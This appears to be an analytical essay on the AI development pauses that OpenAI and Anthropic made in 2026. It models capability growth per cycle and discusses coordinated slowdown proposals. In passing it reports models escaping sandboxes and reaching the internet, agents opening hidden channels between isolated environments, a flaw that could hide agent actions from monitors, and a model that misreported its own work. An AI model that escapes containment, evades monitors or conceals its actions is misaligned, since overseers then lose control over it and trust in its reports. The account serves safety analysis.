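Developers who can't repair faults fast enough can also slow the growth of capability. They can stop training stronger models, delay the next one, or finish a model and keep it from the public. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic did all three in 2026, mostly for weeks at a time. When culture began to change people faster than genes could respond, natural selection had no way to hold culture back until genes caught up.

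### What a pause does to growth per cycle

If a developer stops all capability work for P months of the correction lag, T, and keeps working on the repair, the formula for growth per cycle becomes:

growth per cycle = 2^((T − P)/D)

If T and D are both four months, capability grows by a factor of 2 per cycle without a pause. An 11-day pause lowers that to about 1.9, a six-week pause to about 1.6, and a 90-day pause to about 1.2. To limit growth to 10% per cycle, the developer would have to pause for about three and a half months out of every four.

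If a pause in capability work also stops the repair work, the lag grows by the length of the pause and growth per cycle goes back to 2, so the developer loses time for no benefit. A pause can easily stop some of the repair work, because developers usually have to run the model to find a fault and often have to train it to repair one.

Pauses are also rarely complete. When a company delays a large training run, its researchers keep finding better methods, which the delayed run can then use all at once. If this research accounts for half of all progress, a six-week delay lowers growth per cycle only to about 1.8.

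Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the value of a pause depends on what people do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because models of that time could not deceive anyone in a significant way or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His point about experiments is fair, but he also wants time for the public to decide how to use the technology, and people could have used a pause for that in 2023.

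### OpenAI's pauses

In early summer, OpenAI paused only its staff's use of the long-running model that had broken out of its sandbox, and it kept retraining the model. This is the best example of a pause that corrected a model, because the company stopped the risky use and continued the work that reduced the risk.

The August pause was broader. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes it to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety policy. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company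 also moved resources to safety.

OpenAI planned to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research. The first two can be quick, but alignment research rarely produces much in two weeks, so the pause itself probably corrected little in the models. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, stopping all progress for two weeks would avoid about 9% growth, and OpenAI did not stop all progress.

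The third pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, and resumed both on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, during the pause, the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to send messages between environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

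OpenAI then repaired these weaknesses, tightened network restrictions, and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company also barred internet access during training. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its programmers had fixed the underlying error in February but did not release a new version, so users went without a finished repair for months.

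All of these conditions for restarting concerned the model's surroundings. A model that looks for a way out will presumably keep looking after the developer closes the known gaps. The correction was still useful, because better isolation protects against every model OpenAI trains there, including those with undiscovered faults. It also took only 11 days, whereas retraining a model not to look for gaps would probably take much longer and might only teach it to hide the behavior.

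On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it relies on in production, but they had not verified this.

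OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, which affected the public more than the pace of research. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects people from its faults. But if the company keeps using the model to build the next one, capability can grow as fast as before, while the developer learns less from public use.

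It is not clear whether OpenAI trained out the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. One fault was that the model failed to tell users what it had done. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fails to mention obstacles to its work more often than earlier models did, which is similar enough to suggest that at least part of the problem remains. OpenAI stayed near the front despite the delay. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's newest public model on Epoch's capabilities index.

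### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, in which its models had broken into real organisations, and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations was right because they harmed strangers, but it doesn't slow capability. It also removes one way of finding faults, so it helps correction only if Anthropic soon replaces the evaluations with safer ones.

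On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that Anthropic had taken a larger step, postponing pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a new base model learns from text. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks, and longer if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

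Anthropic is moving staff to safety work while it delays its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run models. More than 100 others are following. Anthropic is also improving its training data and environments, and it now assesses whether major new algorithms would make models harder to monitor before adopting them. It has repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving staff can both shorten the correction lag and slow capability, which a pause alone doesn't do.

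Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models, but smaller research projects continue, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the essay. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, points out that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, which the prospectus explained as protection against theft of the model's weights. One critic quoted in the article thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and presented this as restraint.

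The prospectus and the essay are compatible, since the essay gives security as one of two reasons. Security also matters for slowing down, because a company can't hold back a model that someone has stolen. But preventing theft doesn't correct a model's behaviour. The alignment work might. The delay is well intended and the plan for using the time is sensible, but nobody can tell whether the work has succeeded until Anthropic has trained and tested the model.

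| Step in 2026 | What stopped | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early summer | Staff use of one long-running model | The model, through retraining, and its monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; the largest planned run until 28 August | Mainly security and monitoring, as far as anyone can tell |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Isolation, monitoring and shutdown systems |
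| OpenAI, late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor with some related faults |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of the next model and some releases | Internal security; effect on the next model unknown |

Amodei also announced a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time the company can use the model for safety work but won't use it for research that makes future models more capable. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares such waits to a control rod in a reactor, because they keep AI from speeding up its own development before people have studied the latest model.

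The wait Anthropic is willing to accept between models is very short. Like OpenAI's two weeks in August, it holds back at most 9% growth, and less in practice because older models keep working. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He writes that if AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of models, the waits would delay that point by 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 to 50 km/h, but he now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

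Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. On the same assumptions, the wait would avoid growth by a factor of up to 1.5 to 1.8 for each model. That is a significant reduction, but Anthropic isn't willing to adopt the wait alone.

### How long one company can wait

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of stronger models to safeguards, used to include a pledge to pause if the safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

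This is strong evidence about incentives, because Anthropic's founders care about AI risk more than most executives do. If they won't promise to stop while a rival is close behind, other companies are unlikely to keep such a promise. Yet Anthropic delayed its next model nine months later, though no pledge required it to. Perhaps a company finds it easier to delay for a few weeks at a time it chooses than to commit to a delay in advance. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise may have had other causes, but investors do not seem to have treated the delay as a disaster.

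The size of a company's lead determines how long it can wait before competitors catch up. Epoch AI has estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. If a lone leader stopped completely, open models that kept their pace would catch up in about that time. Anthropic's six weeks use up about a third of that lead, and a 90-day wait would use three-quarters.

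Four months is enough to repair many single faults, but it is much less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. ABC News reports that he puts the lead over Chinese models a little higher, at rarely more than six to 12 months, but says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader that waits for safety will therefore probably lose its lead to another American company first.

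These estimates are rough. Public models can make a lead look smaller than it is, because companies keep stronger ones to themselves. Followers may also slow down when the leader stops, since some of them learn from its models. But a company also needs its lead to stay in business, and it can use that lead for safety work only once.

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a dispute about whether a company should stop even if its rivals do not. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander, a blogger who follows AI closely, supports a global pause but opposes a campaign centred on getting individual companies and employees to stop. If a global pause fails, he wants to keep open a fallback in which the more careful companies gain as much lead as they can, build very powerful AI first, and then use that lead to make it safe before a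 rival catches up.

Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that this amounts to openly racing to dominate, since in both plans the people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, claims only medium confidence in his argument. A more practical weakness of the fallback is that building a lead speeds up the field, because rivals copy methods and investors pay for more chips. Some of the time the leader hopes to use later is therefore time that everyone loses now.

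Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that companies need a lead and some market power to pay for expensive precautions, and that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. An AI company sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. His argument is right about a single company that stops for a long time, but it doesn't count against short pauses, which the leaders have made several times without falling behind.

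### Slowing together

If no company can wait long enough alone, several would have to wait at once. Amodei's September essay, which links to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, proposes three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training. He wrote the essay after the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet.

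The evaluators come first because nobody will slow down if a rival might be cheating. Anthropic had made this point in June, when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. The leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, one of the critics in that article, thought Amodei really wanted to keep going at full speed.

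OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to admit evaluators too. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither company is giving the full access it promised, since both have trade secrets to protect. This weakens the plan, because evaluators can't confirm that a company has stopped using a secret training method if they can't see it.

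An agreement also needs a way to measure speed. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold until its safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay doesn't propose any values. This comes close to a legal limit on capability growth per cycle, but there is no scale for measuring the size of a capability gain. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. Measuring it takes little compute, and it falls smoothly as models improve, but it would miss most of what a model gains from later training, such as persistence on long tasks.

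MacAskill's main worry about a halt is that it would give laggards time to catch up. If AI development resumed before anyone had solved alignment, more companies would be in the race, which would make it harder to slow a second time. The worry is strongest for a halt that covers only the leaders. It would apply much less to an agreement that also bound the laggards, though such an agreement is much harder to reach.

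In a later exchange about his review, he wrote that he keeps changing his mind but leans towards thinking that slightly faster progress now would be good, because society would wake up earlier and a shortage of chips would limit how far automated research could run. He wants to slow down once AI is rapidly improving AI. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed suggests that this may already be happening, in which case his reasoning now favours slowing.

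Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. If everyone stopped together, only the first reason would no longer apply. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and to explain why he thinks he would notice if AI could not be built safely. Both requests are reasonable, since all that remains of the old pledge is the promise to stop if AI cannot be built safely.

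Others fear the opposite mistake, a halt that would be hard to lift. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers this unlikely, because people won't forget a technology that could do them so much good. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She is probably right if the chance of catastrophe is more than slight, but most opponents of regulation don't believe it is.

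Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the September essay. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two countries did agree that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help each side learn of faults sooner but doesn't slow AI development.

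Congress may be more receptive. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, which goes further than Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In Punto Informatico's view, the new Democratic majority makes a law on AI development more likely, but Trump could veto it.
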